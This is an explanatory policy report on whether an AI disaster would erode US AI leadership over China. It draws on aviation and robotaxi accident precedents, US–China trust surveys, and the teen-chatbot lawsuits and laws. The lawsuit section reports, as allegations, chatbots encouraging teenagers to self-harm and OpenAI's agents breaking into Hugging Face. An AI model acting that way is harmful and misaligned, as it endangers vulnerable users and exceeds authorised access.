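On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another plane. A tire burst, a piece of it hit the wing and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. All 109 people on board died, along with four on the ground. No passenger had died on a Concorde in its previous 24 years of service, but the whole fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, about as many as the world's Boeing 737s made in a week. One crash therefore gave Concorde one of the worst safety records of any airliner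 then flying.

British Airways kept flying its Concordes for three more weeks, until the British and French authorities withdrew the plane's certificate. Engineers lined the fuel tanks with Kevlar, and Michelin developed a tougher tire. Both airlines resumed flights in November 2001. In April 2003 they announced that they would retire the plane that year, citing falling passenger numbers and rising maintenance costs. Airbus no longer wanted to provide technical support.

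The crash can explain at most the timing of this decision. Airlines had once held options to buy more than 70 Concordes, but Pan Am and TWA gave theirs up in January 1973 and most others followed. That spring the FAA banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States because of sonic booms, which closed the routes between American cities to Concorde. Oil prices quadrupled within a year, and on an Atlantic crossing Concorde burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 with four times as many seats.

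Only Air France and British Airways flew Concorde, with seven each, and production stopped in 1979, so the airlines had to spread the cost of spare parts and specialist engineers over a handful of aging aircraft. Concorde returned to service two months after September 11, 2001, when business travel across the Atlantic had slumped. The grounding may also have driven away some regular customers, who had spent more than a year flying on ordinary jets for a fraction of the fare. Without the crash, Concorde would probably have flown for a few more years, but supersonic travel would not have spread.

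The American supersonic airliner complicates the claim that backlash endangers national leadership. Opponents objected to its cost, its noise and its possible effects on the atmosphere, and in 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end the funding. Supporters warned that the country was giving up its leadership in aviation to Europe and the Soviet Union. Britain and France won the race to supersonic travel but lost a great deal of money on it, while Boeing's slower 747 came to dominate long-distance routes. A backlash can therefore make a country lose a race that was not worth winning. People who worry about China would reply that AI is far more valuable than a faster airliner, and most of the evidence supports them.

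### How Britain lost its lead in jet airliners

The de Havilland Comet is the closest precedent for a country losing its lead through accidents. In May 1952, Britain's state airline, BOAC, used it to start the world's first jet passenger service, more than six years before any American airline flew a jet. The Comet was much faster and smoother than propeller planes, and even Pan Am ordered some.

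In January 1954, a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC stopped flying the plane, made about 60 modifications without knowing the cause and resumed service in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the plane's certificate. Investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal, fatigued by repeated pressurization, tore open at the corner of an opening in the cabin, where the stress was greatest. De Havilland's own test cabin had survived many more cycles, but earlier tests at higher pressure had accidentally strengthened it.

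The Comet accidents had a very high signal value because, until investigators knew the cause, every Comet might have had the same flaw. The DC-10 was flying again after five weeks, but de Havilland took four years to bring a redesigned Comet into airline service.

The new Comet began flying across the Atlantic on October 4, 1958, and Pan Am started jet service with the Boeing 707 22 days later. The 707 was faster and carried about twice as many passengers. Boeing delivered more than 850 of them to airlines, while de Havilland built little more than 110 Comets of all versions. Boeing and its American rival Douglas also learned about metal fatigue from the British, who published their findings while both companies were still designing their jets.

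The crashes gave Boeing time, but it had other advantages. It had already built large jet bombers with swept-back wings for the US Air Force, and in 1952, before the 1954 accidents, it decided to build the prototype of the 707. The Air Force then ordered hundreds of tankers based on that prototype, which paid for much of the engineering. American airlines were also the largest market in the world. The first Comets carried only 36 passengers and could not cross the Atlantic without stopping, so Boeing would probably have overtaken de Havilland by the early 1960s anyway. Without the crashes, though, de Havilland would have had about four years as the only Western seller of jet airliners, and perhaps the money for a larger successor. The Soviet Union also took advantage of the gap with its Tupolev Tu-104, which was the only jet airliner in regular service from 1956 until the new Comet arrived,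 although few countries outside the Soviet bloc bought it.

Boeing later went through a milder version of this. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and 380 in 2019, when Europe's Airbus delivered 863. Air travel did not suffer, but the lead passed to a foreign rival. Boeing kept most of its customers because Airbus had no spare planes, and airlines that switched would have had to wait years.

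### One collision and two robotaxi companies

Robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves, have already gone through something like this on a small scale. Cruise, a company that GM controlled, had been running them in San Francisco since 2021. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian there and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car. According to a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, the car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over rather than stay put. The car then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, until a mismatch in its wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop.

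Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but would not have driven on without checking. The collision caused the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings that day with federal and state regulators, Cruise staff tried to play the full video over poor internet connections and did not mention the dragging aloud. They were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of withholding the facts. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM, called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

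The suspension also followed other crashes and, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, increasing public pushback against robotaxis. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

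Cruise was resuming operations when GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an "increasingly competitive" market. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million of revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Like Concorde, Cruise was already vulnerable before its accident. It was losing money, while Concorde, which British Airways had flown at an operating profit since the 1980s, depended on a tiny, aging fleet that was costly to maintain. The accident probably mattered more to Cruise than the 2000 crash did to Concorde, because Cruise's main competitor could expand during the year Cruise lost.

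That competitor was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. California's regulators did not suspend its permit. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, and by October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities and had a valuation of $126 billion (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). California acted only against the company at fault, whereas federal regulators responded to Three Mile Island by imposing new requirements on every reactor builder.

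In spring 2026, some Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, and others drove into floodwater. Waymo told the federal road safety agency that the freeway problem came from software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). It took its cars off freeways in May and recalled 3,871 of them for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. A separate recall for flooding covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

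Demand recovered about as quickly as it does after an airline crash. Waymo's weekly rides in California averaged about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August, then rose to a record 357,000 in September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo returned to the freeways at the end of July. Its collision rate, counting even the slightest contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable figures. None of these failures killed anyone, so Waymo's recovery doesn't show how the public would react if a robotaxi killed a family.

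Waymo has also had a patient owner. The Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, and Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles that quarter without a passenger. GM gave up on Cruise even though Cruise's quarterly losses had averaged far less. If Alphabet's shareholders lost patience, an accident could prompt the company to close Waymo as well.

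### What decided survival, and how AI compares

Slovic's theory explains the outcomes for cars and nuclear power well, but those for aircraft less well. Passengers kept flying on the DC-10 after a crash that killed hundreds, and Concorde's retirement had more to do with fuel and maintenance costs than with dread. Fear matters most when it influences someone who can stop the technology, such as a regulator, a legislature or an owner tired of losing money. What happens next depends largely on economics. Reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, and Concorde and Cruise were both expensive to keep running, so their owners had little reason to fight for them. Airlines and car companies had growing markets to protect.

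AI companies also have fast-growing markets, but many depend on investors willing to fund heavy spending for years. A disaster that frightened investors could do these companies more harm than one that frightened users. Similarly, GM's decision to stop funding Cruise did the company more lasting damage than its passengers' reaction did.

AI resembles cars in how many people use it. Office workers, students and programmers who rely on it every day would resist a ban, and their experience makes a chatbot's mistakes seem less ominous to them. The most capable models are closer to Concorde, because leading companies already limit some of them to a few selected customers. Restricting those models would anger few voters, even though the American lead depends on them. The disasters that worry CNAS, such as an engineered virus or a power grid failure, would also score near the top of Slovic's scales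 for dread and unfamiliarity.

American AI is easier to replace than AI as a whole. Few people who depend on AI would go back to working without it, just as few travelers gave up flying after a crash. But someone who stops trusting one company's model can switch to another within minutes, whereas Boeing's customers would have had to wait years for an Airbus. If the disaster discredited one American company, most of its users would probably switch to another. If it discredited American AI in general, or if new rules made American models worse or harder to get, some users at home and many abroad could switch to Chinese ones. Britain similarly lost its lead in jet airliners after the Comet crashes, even though aviation survived.

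AI is weakest in learning from failures. In 2025, CNAS called for a federal system of incident reports, which aviation had had for decades. AI failures can also be harder to explain. Exponent could trace the Cruise car's movement to a particular wrong decision because engineers had programmed a separate response for each kind of collision. A large AI model learns its behavior from data, and researchers often cannot say why it did something harmful or whether it will do it again. Many copies of the same model also run at once, so they all share any flaw, as the Comets shared a flaw in their cabins. A company can send a repair to every copy overnight, but only after it knows what to repair. If investigators took a year to find out, American companies would lose more than their lead of six to eight months.

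## How much more wary of AI are Americans than Chinese?

The argument depends on an AI disaster hurting the United States more than it would hurt China, and one possible reason it would is that Americans already distrust the technology. In Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), an online survey by a public relations firm, 87 percent of Chinese respondents and 32 percent of Americans trusted AI. The real gap is probably smaller than 55 points, because of who answers surveys in China and how they answer, but it is unlikely to be zero.

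### The international surveys

Edelman questioned about 1,000 people in each of five countries from October 17 to 27, 2025, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. It counted people as trusting AI if they chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale. Another question used a five-point scale from rejecting the growing use of AI to embracing it. The last row of the table comes from Edelman (2026), a separate survey of 28 countries, and averages the shares of people who trust business, government, the media and nongovernmental organizations.

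| Percent who | China | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trust AI | 87 | 32 | 36 | 39 |
| embrace its growing use | 54 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| reject its growing use | 10 | 49 | 46 | 42 |
| trust institutions in general | 80 | 47 | 44 | 44 |

The United States is the most hostile to AI of these countries, but Britain and Germany are close behind. Americans' trust in AI also rose by only two points between November 2023 and October 2025, compared with nine points in China and ten in Britain.

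In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese and 39 percent of Americans agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Canada, at 40 percent, and the Netherlands, at 36 percent, were close to the United States. Ipsos repeated the survey between March 21 and April 4, 2025, with 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Across all the countries, 59 percent agreed that such products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent agreed that they made them nervous. According to Stanford HAI, people in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half of them were nervous.

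The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG defined trust more practically. From November 2024 to January 2025 they asked 48,340 people in 47 countries, also online, whether they relied on AI's output to make decisions and felt comfortable giving AI tools the information those tools needed. In most North American and European countries, between 40 and 48 percent of employees trusted AI at work. Trust was much higher in China, India and several other emerging economies.

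So the United States is fairly typical of Western countries, and China of fast-growing ones. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, describes the same division in a Gallup survey of 37 countries. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds distrust almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. But it tracks trust in brands such as ChatGPT, and in Edelman's survey, Germans trusted AI hardly more than the British did.

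Rich democracies aren't necessarily wary of AI. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, not including China, whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with 16 percent in South Korea. Ipsos found that more than 60 percent of people in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67 percent of Americans expected the opposite.

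### American opinion in 2026

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel (Pew Research Center, 2026). In June 2026, 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. The 10 percent figure that McGuire cites in predicting a backlash is the share who were more excited in the June 2025 survey.

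Americans' concern about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. But the trend differs by age. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30, who have most of their working lives ahead of them, and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

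Much of the worry is about jobs. McClain and Park found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

Other polls also put the hostile share at about half. In an NBC News poll that McGuire cites, 46 percent of voters had negative views of AI and 26 percent had positive ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent thought the reverse, little changed from March. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders,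 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slow.

### Few people put AI first

Voters can dislike AI without caring enough about it to change their vote. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in spring 2026 McGuire noted that AI was not on the resulting list, because too few people had mentioned it.

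The issue looks much more urgent in polls that name it for respondents. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could call every item on the poll's list important, and most said the same about economic growth and the environment.

Gallup's question may understate AI's political importance, because people who worry about its effects can name a different problem. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. If asked to name the country's biggest problem, a voter like that might well say jobs or the economy.

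Americans feel more strongly about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Seven in ten opposed building one in their area, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Data centers had become prominent in major political races by October, while few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. If a disaster made AI a leading national issue, either party could still claim the issue.

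### How much of the gap is real?

The Chinese figures come from online surveys, and about a fifth of China's population doesn't use the internet. Edelman describes its samples as representative by age, gender and region, but does not mention education or whether people live in cities. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to include too many young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI notes that the country differences in the Melbourne study remained after controlling for age and education, but people who join survey panels may also be unusually keen on technology. Missing the offline population cannot explain the gap by itself, because Edelman's 87 percent would still be about 70 if none of those people trusted AI.

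Chinese respondents may also hide their opinions. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this in 2024 with list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Over 90 percent of their Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. In the list experiments, the estimated share was between 50 and 70 percent. AI is a less dangerous subject than the Party, but the government has made it a national priority. Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI.

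In the worst case, surveys in China understate opposition to the Party by about 40 points. If they understated distrust of AI by as much, Chinese trust in AI would be 47 percent, still well above America's 32. It would come close to America's, at about 38 percent, only under the further extreme assumption that the whole offline population also distrusts AI.

A third problem is that some respondents may agree with whatever a survey proposes or choose high numbers on any scale. Edelman's data contain signs of this. Between 83 and 88 percent of Chinese respondents trusted each group they were asked about, including chief executives, scientists, and friends and family, to tell the truth about AI. American trust ranged from 27 percent for chief executives to 71 percent for friends and family. However, Ipsos's respondents in China mostly agreed with the favorable statements about AI but not with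 the one about nervousness, whereas people who agreed with everything would have accepted both.

Answering style should affect the embrace-or-reject question less, since both ends of its scale are definite opinions. On that question the gap between the countries is 37 points, compared with 55 for trust in AI. Chinese respondents also trust institutions 33 points more than Americans do. If answering style explained all of that difference, 22 points of the gap in trust in AI would remain. A real gap of 20 to 40 points is a reasonable guess.

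Lau and Nugroho note in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question people easily understand in one country can confuse them in another. Chinese and American respondents may also have quite different products in mind when they read "AI".

Past growth gives Chinese people a sound reason for optimism about AI. After inflation, output per person in China is roughly six times what it was in 2000, while American output per person has grown by a little over a third. People who associate new technology with rising incomes could reasonably expect AI to raise incomes further. The gap between American and Chinese wariness would then be genuine, but it might not last if China's growth stayed slow. There is no sign yet that younger Chinese people are losing trust in AI. In Edelman's survey, 88 percent of those aged 18 to 34 trusted it, compared with 86 percent of those over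 55.

Chinese people do worry about AI, however. In the same survey, 39 percent thought business leaders were not fully honest with employees about job cuts and AI. Among the poorest quarter, 36 percent expected AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 21 percent of the richest quarter. The American figures were 65 and 47 percent. In a small 2023 poll of Chinese researchers, practitioners and enthusiasts by Yi Zeng's group in Beijing, more than 90 percent wanted ethics and safety rules for every large AI model, but only about a quarter supported a six-month pause in training stronger ones. The respondents knew and cared more about AI than most people do, so the poll doesn't show how common concern about safety is in China.

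### What the polls can predict

Americans' general dislike of AI has not stopped them from using it more. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49 percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. Pew changed the question slightly between the two surveys, but the rise is too large to be explained by that change. Over the same period, the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI barely changed.

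People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. Gottfried and colleagues report that 40 percent expected AI to harm society over 20 years and 16 percent expected it to help. For their own lives, 31 percent expected harm and 23 percent expected help. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and one in 20 said they hurt it.

Genetically modified food is a more extreme case. In 2020 only 27 percent of Americans considered it safe, yet more than 90 percent of the country's corn and soybean acreage is planted with genetically modified crops. Farmers choose the seed, and shoppers rarely notice. General polls about a technology are poor predictors of its adoption when someone other than the people polled makes the decision. They should predict better when people vote directly on something near them, as residents sometimes do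 with data centers.

In a 2026 column in The Manila Times, Ngaire Woods, a dean at Oxford University, cites the same fall in confidence in genetically modified food but draws a different lesson, that in a crisis "public distrust can derail an entire technology". Woods gives the example of Germany's retreat from nuclear power after Fukushima.

Wary people would probably react more strongly to a disaster. To people who already expect harm from AI, an accident would have what Slovic calls high signal value. They would also be slow to accept reassurance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

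Many Americans already support restrictions on AI. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

These voters lack a reason to put AI first, and a disaster could supply one. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term *focusing event* for a sudden harmful event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. On this view, a disaster could push AI onto the agenda without changing anyone's mind about it, because half the country is already hostile and would only need to start paying attention.

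This is still an inference, because all of these polls were taken before any AI disaster had happened. The history of nuclear power in the US also fits it poorly, since most Americans supported nuclear power before Three Mile Island and hostility followed the accident. Germany fits better because it had planned its nuclear phase-out before the Fukushima accident, but it is only one country.

Existing distrust could even soften a disaster's effect on public opinion. People who expect AI to cause harm may be less shocked when it does, and most Americans who are hostile to AI already think so poorly of it that their opinion can't fall much further. Edelman found that, on average across the five countries, only 18 percent of AI users who rejected its growing use had personally had a very bad experience with it. Their opinion rests mainly on what they expect to happen or have heard from others,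 so it could harden after a disaster or soften if years passed without one. Chinese people trust AI more, so their trust could fall much further.

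## What did the lawsuits over teenagers and chatbots change?

Since October 2024, American parents have sued AI companies over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Each suit concerned harm to a few people at most, so none involved a disaster on the scale CNAS has in mind. But the plaintiffs blamed the AI itself, and politicians of both parties responded, so the cases offer a small test of the claim that harm from AI leads to lasting restrictions. Within a year of the first suit, states passed laws that mostly concern children and companion chatbots, programs designed to act as friends or partners. These laws don't limit how companies train their strongest models.

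### The suits

Megan Garcia brought the first case in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders in August 2024. More suits followed over the next 13 months, and the table lists the main ones.

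| Case | Filed | Main allegation | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 22, 2024 | A defective app caused a 14-year-old's death | Settled |
| Two Texas parents against the same companies | December 9, 2024 | Chatbots encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and exposed an 11-year-old to sexual content | Settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 26, 2025 | ChatGPT drew a 16-year-old away from his family and worsened his suicidal thoughts | No finding of liability |
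| Seven suits against OpenAI | November 6, 2025 | ChatGPT contributed to four deaths by suicide and three mental health crises | No finding of liability |

Only one of the seven people in the November 2025 suits was a teenager. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week to launch it before Google's Gemini. If they are right, competition between American companies contributed to the harm.

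Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that its app was not a product under product liability law. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. According to Moen's (2026) review of the court dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on May 20, 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

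Conway also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, and not the ideas it expressed. This gave other families a way to sue over an app's design without asking a court to judge the chatbot's words. The ruling let the case proceed to the exchange of evidence but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

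OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and blamed misuse of the product, since its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent. It also said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it.

Moen reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026. Garcia and the companies agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and Garcia gave up the claims for good in October. The terms are not public. The agreement was part of a larger one with "numerous claimants", so the first wave of suits ended without resolving whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

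### From the first suit to the first law

State officials reacted first. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Character.AI three days after the Texas parents sued. In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it. New York passed a law on AI companions as part of its state budget in May 2025, less than seven months after Garcia sued. The law requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

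The federal government did little until the summer of 2025. In August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children. The Raine family sued the day after that warning. On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children. The FTC was conducting a study, not prosecuting the companies. On September 16, Adam Raine's father and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. The hearing came only three weeks after the Raine suit, but the Reuters report had already prompted a Senate inquiry.

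California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, almost a year after Garcia sued. The law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are not human and to have a plan for users in a mental health crisis. For minors, operators must also block sexual content and prompt regular breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Families can sue companies that break the law.

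On the same day that he signed the narrower bill, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which the legislature had passed after the same scandals. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. No company could easily guarantee that its chatbot met this standard, because the underlying model learns its behavior from data. Newsom said the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products.

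### What the states and Congress did in 2026

The number of proposals then grew quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Far fewer became law. In April, Nebraska became only the fourth state to enact one that year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

In September 2026, California enacted another chatbot law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. Companies can face legal liability if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the bill. In October, New York banned certain chatbot behavior with children. ABC News' *New York enacts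 ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) describes the ban as going further than earlier restrictions.

Congress has considered a harsher measure, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for companies to let chatbots solicit sexual conduct or self-harm from children. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The U.S. Congress's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 cosponsors, including the Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, two of the Senate's firmest opponents of China.

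The House chose a milder approach. The committee's version of its children's online safety package would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to prompt users to take a break after three hours of uninterrupted use, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House passed the package 267 to 117 in June 2026 without a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to prevent harm to young users and which senators considered essential. In August, nearly two years after the first suit, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

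State attorneys general sued chatbot companies without waiting for Congress to act. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly alleging that it had falsely told parents and other customers that ChatGPT was safe. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that states should make rules for the whole industry.

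These later suits go well beyond children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states also object to poor medical and tax advice, the collection of personal data, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that commit computer crimes. The example cited is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa added a separate count on how OpenAI tests such agents. The attorneys general had found a legal method for cases about children and were now applying it to AI in general.

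### What the companies changed and what it cost them

Companies often acted before any law required them to. Character.AI announced new safety features on the day Garcia sued and later gave teenagers a separate, more restricted model. In November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine suit, and then a system that estimates users' ages so ChatGPT can treat likely minors more cautiously. It added ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

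The changes at Character.AI may have worked. Kentucky's complaint, made public in full in October 2026, described conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behavior, though one journalist's test is weak evidence.

Character.AI was also hurt the most. It filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and is still operating while it looks for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also points to its trouble earning revenue. The ban on teenagers probably explains little of this, because the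 company had said minors made up less than a tenth of its roughly 20 million monthly users. Like Cruise, Character.AI was financially weak before the public turned on it. Its failure did little harm to American leadership in the best models, since it had largely stopped building its own after its founders left for Google.

OpenAI shows no comparable damage. By its own count, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 400 million in February 2025 to about 900 million a year later, a period that includes the Raine suit and the seven that followed. It released GPT-5.1 six days after those seven suits and GPT-5.2 a month later. The clearest delay was to a setting for erotic conversations with verified adults, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised for December 2025. The company postponed it to improve its estimates of users' ages.

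User numbers would not reflect OpenAI's legal fees, possible damages or the time its engineers spend building safeguards. The size of these, and of the private settlements, is not public. But if the suits had delayed OpenAI's main models by even a few months, the delay should have been visible in the release dates.

### Social media companies took much longer to pay

Instagram opened in 2010. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of its parent company, now called Meta, leaked internal research on the app's effects on teenagers. Families began suing Meta in 2022, and 42 attorneys general sued it in 2023. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against the company in March 2026, and in August it settled with the states for $942 million. It also agreed to limit how minors use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*).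 The states' settlement came nearly 16 years after Instagram's launch and cost Meta less than two days of its 2025 revenue. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia little more than three years after it opened to the public in September 2022.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 helps explain the difference. It protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Social media companies relied on it for years, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so the defense is much weaker for chatbot companies. Character Technologies did not use it to seek dismissal of Garcia's case.

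Lawyers' and legislators' experience with social media, and anger at it, also helped speed up the reaction to chatbots. One of the law firms behind the chatbot suits had been founded to sue social media companies, and it had already learned to attack an app's design instead of its content. At the committee vote on the GUARD Act, Senator Blumenthal cited social media as the reason not to let AI companies regulate themselves, saying "I'm done with 'trust us'", according to his office.

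### Hasty or targeted?

Opponents of the new laws think they are too hasty. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns of "moral panic" and of a patchwork of state laws that would be hard to obey. The paper, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules, favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. It argues that age verification and blanket bans have already failed with social media. Bills do define "chatbot" differently, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), so the same program could be covered by one state's law but not another's.

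The GUARD Act comes closest to panicked regulation. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties groups consider the act's language too broad. The act would also require adults to prove their age to use a chatbot. The main laws that have passed look less like panicked regulation. SB 243 spent more than seven months in the legislature, and its requirements address the harms that parents described in court. Several safeguards in SB 243 and SB 1119 resemble features that leading companies were already adding.

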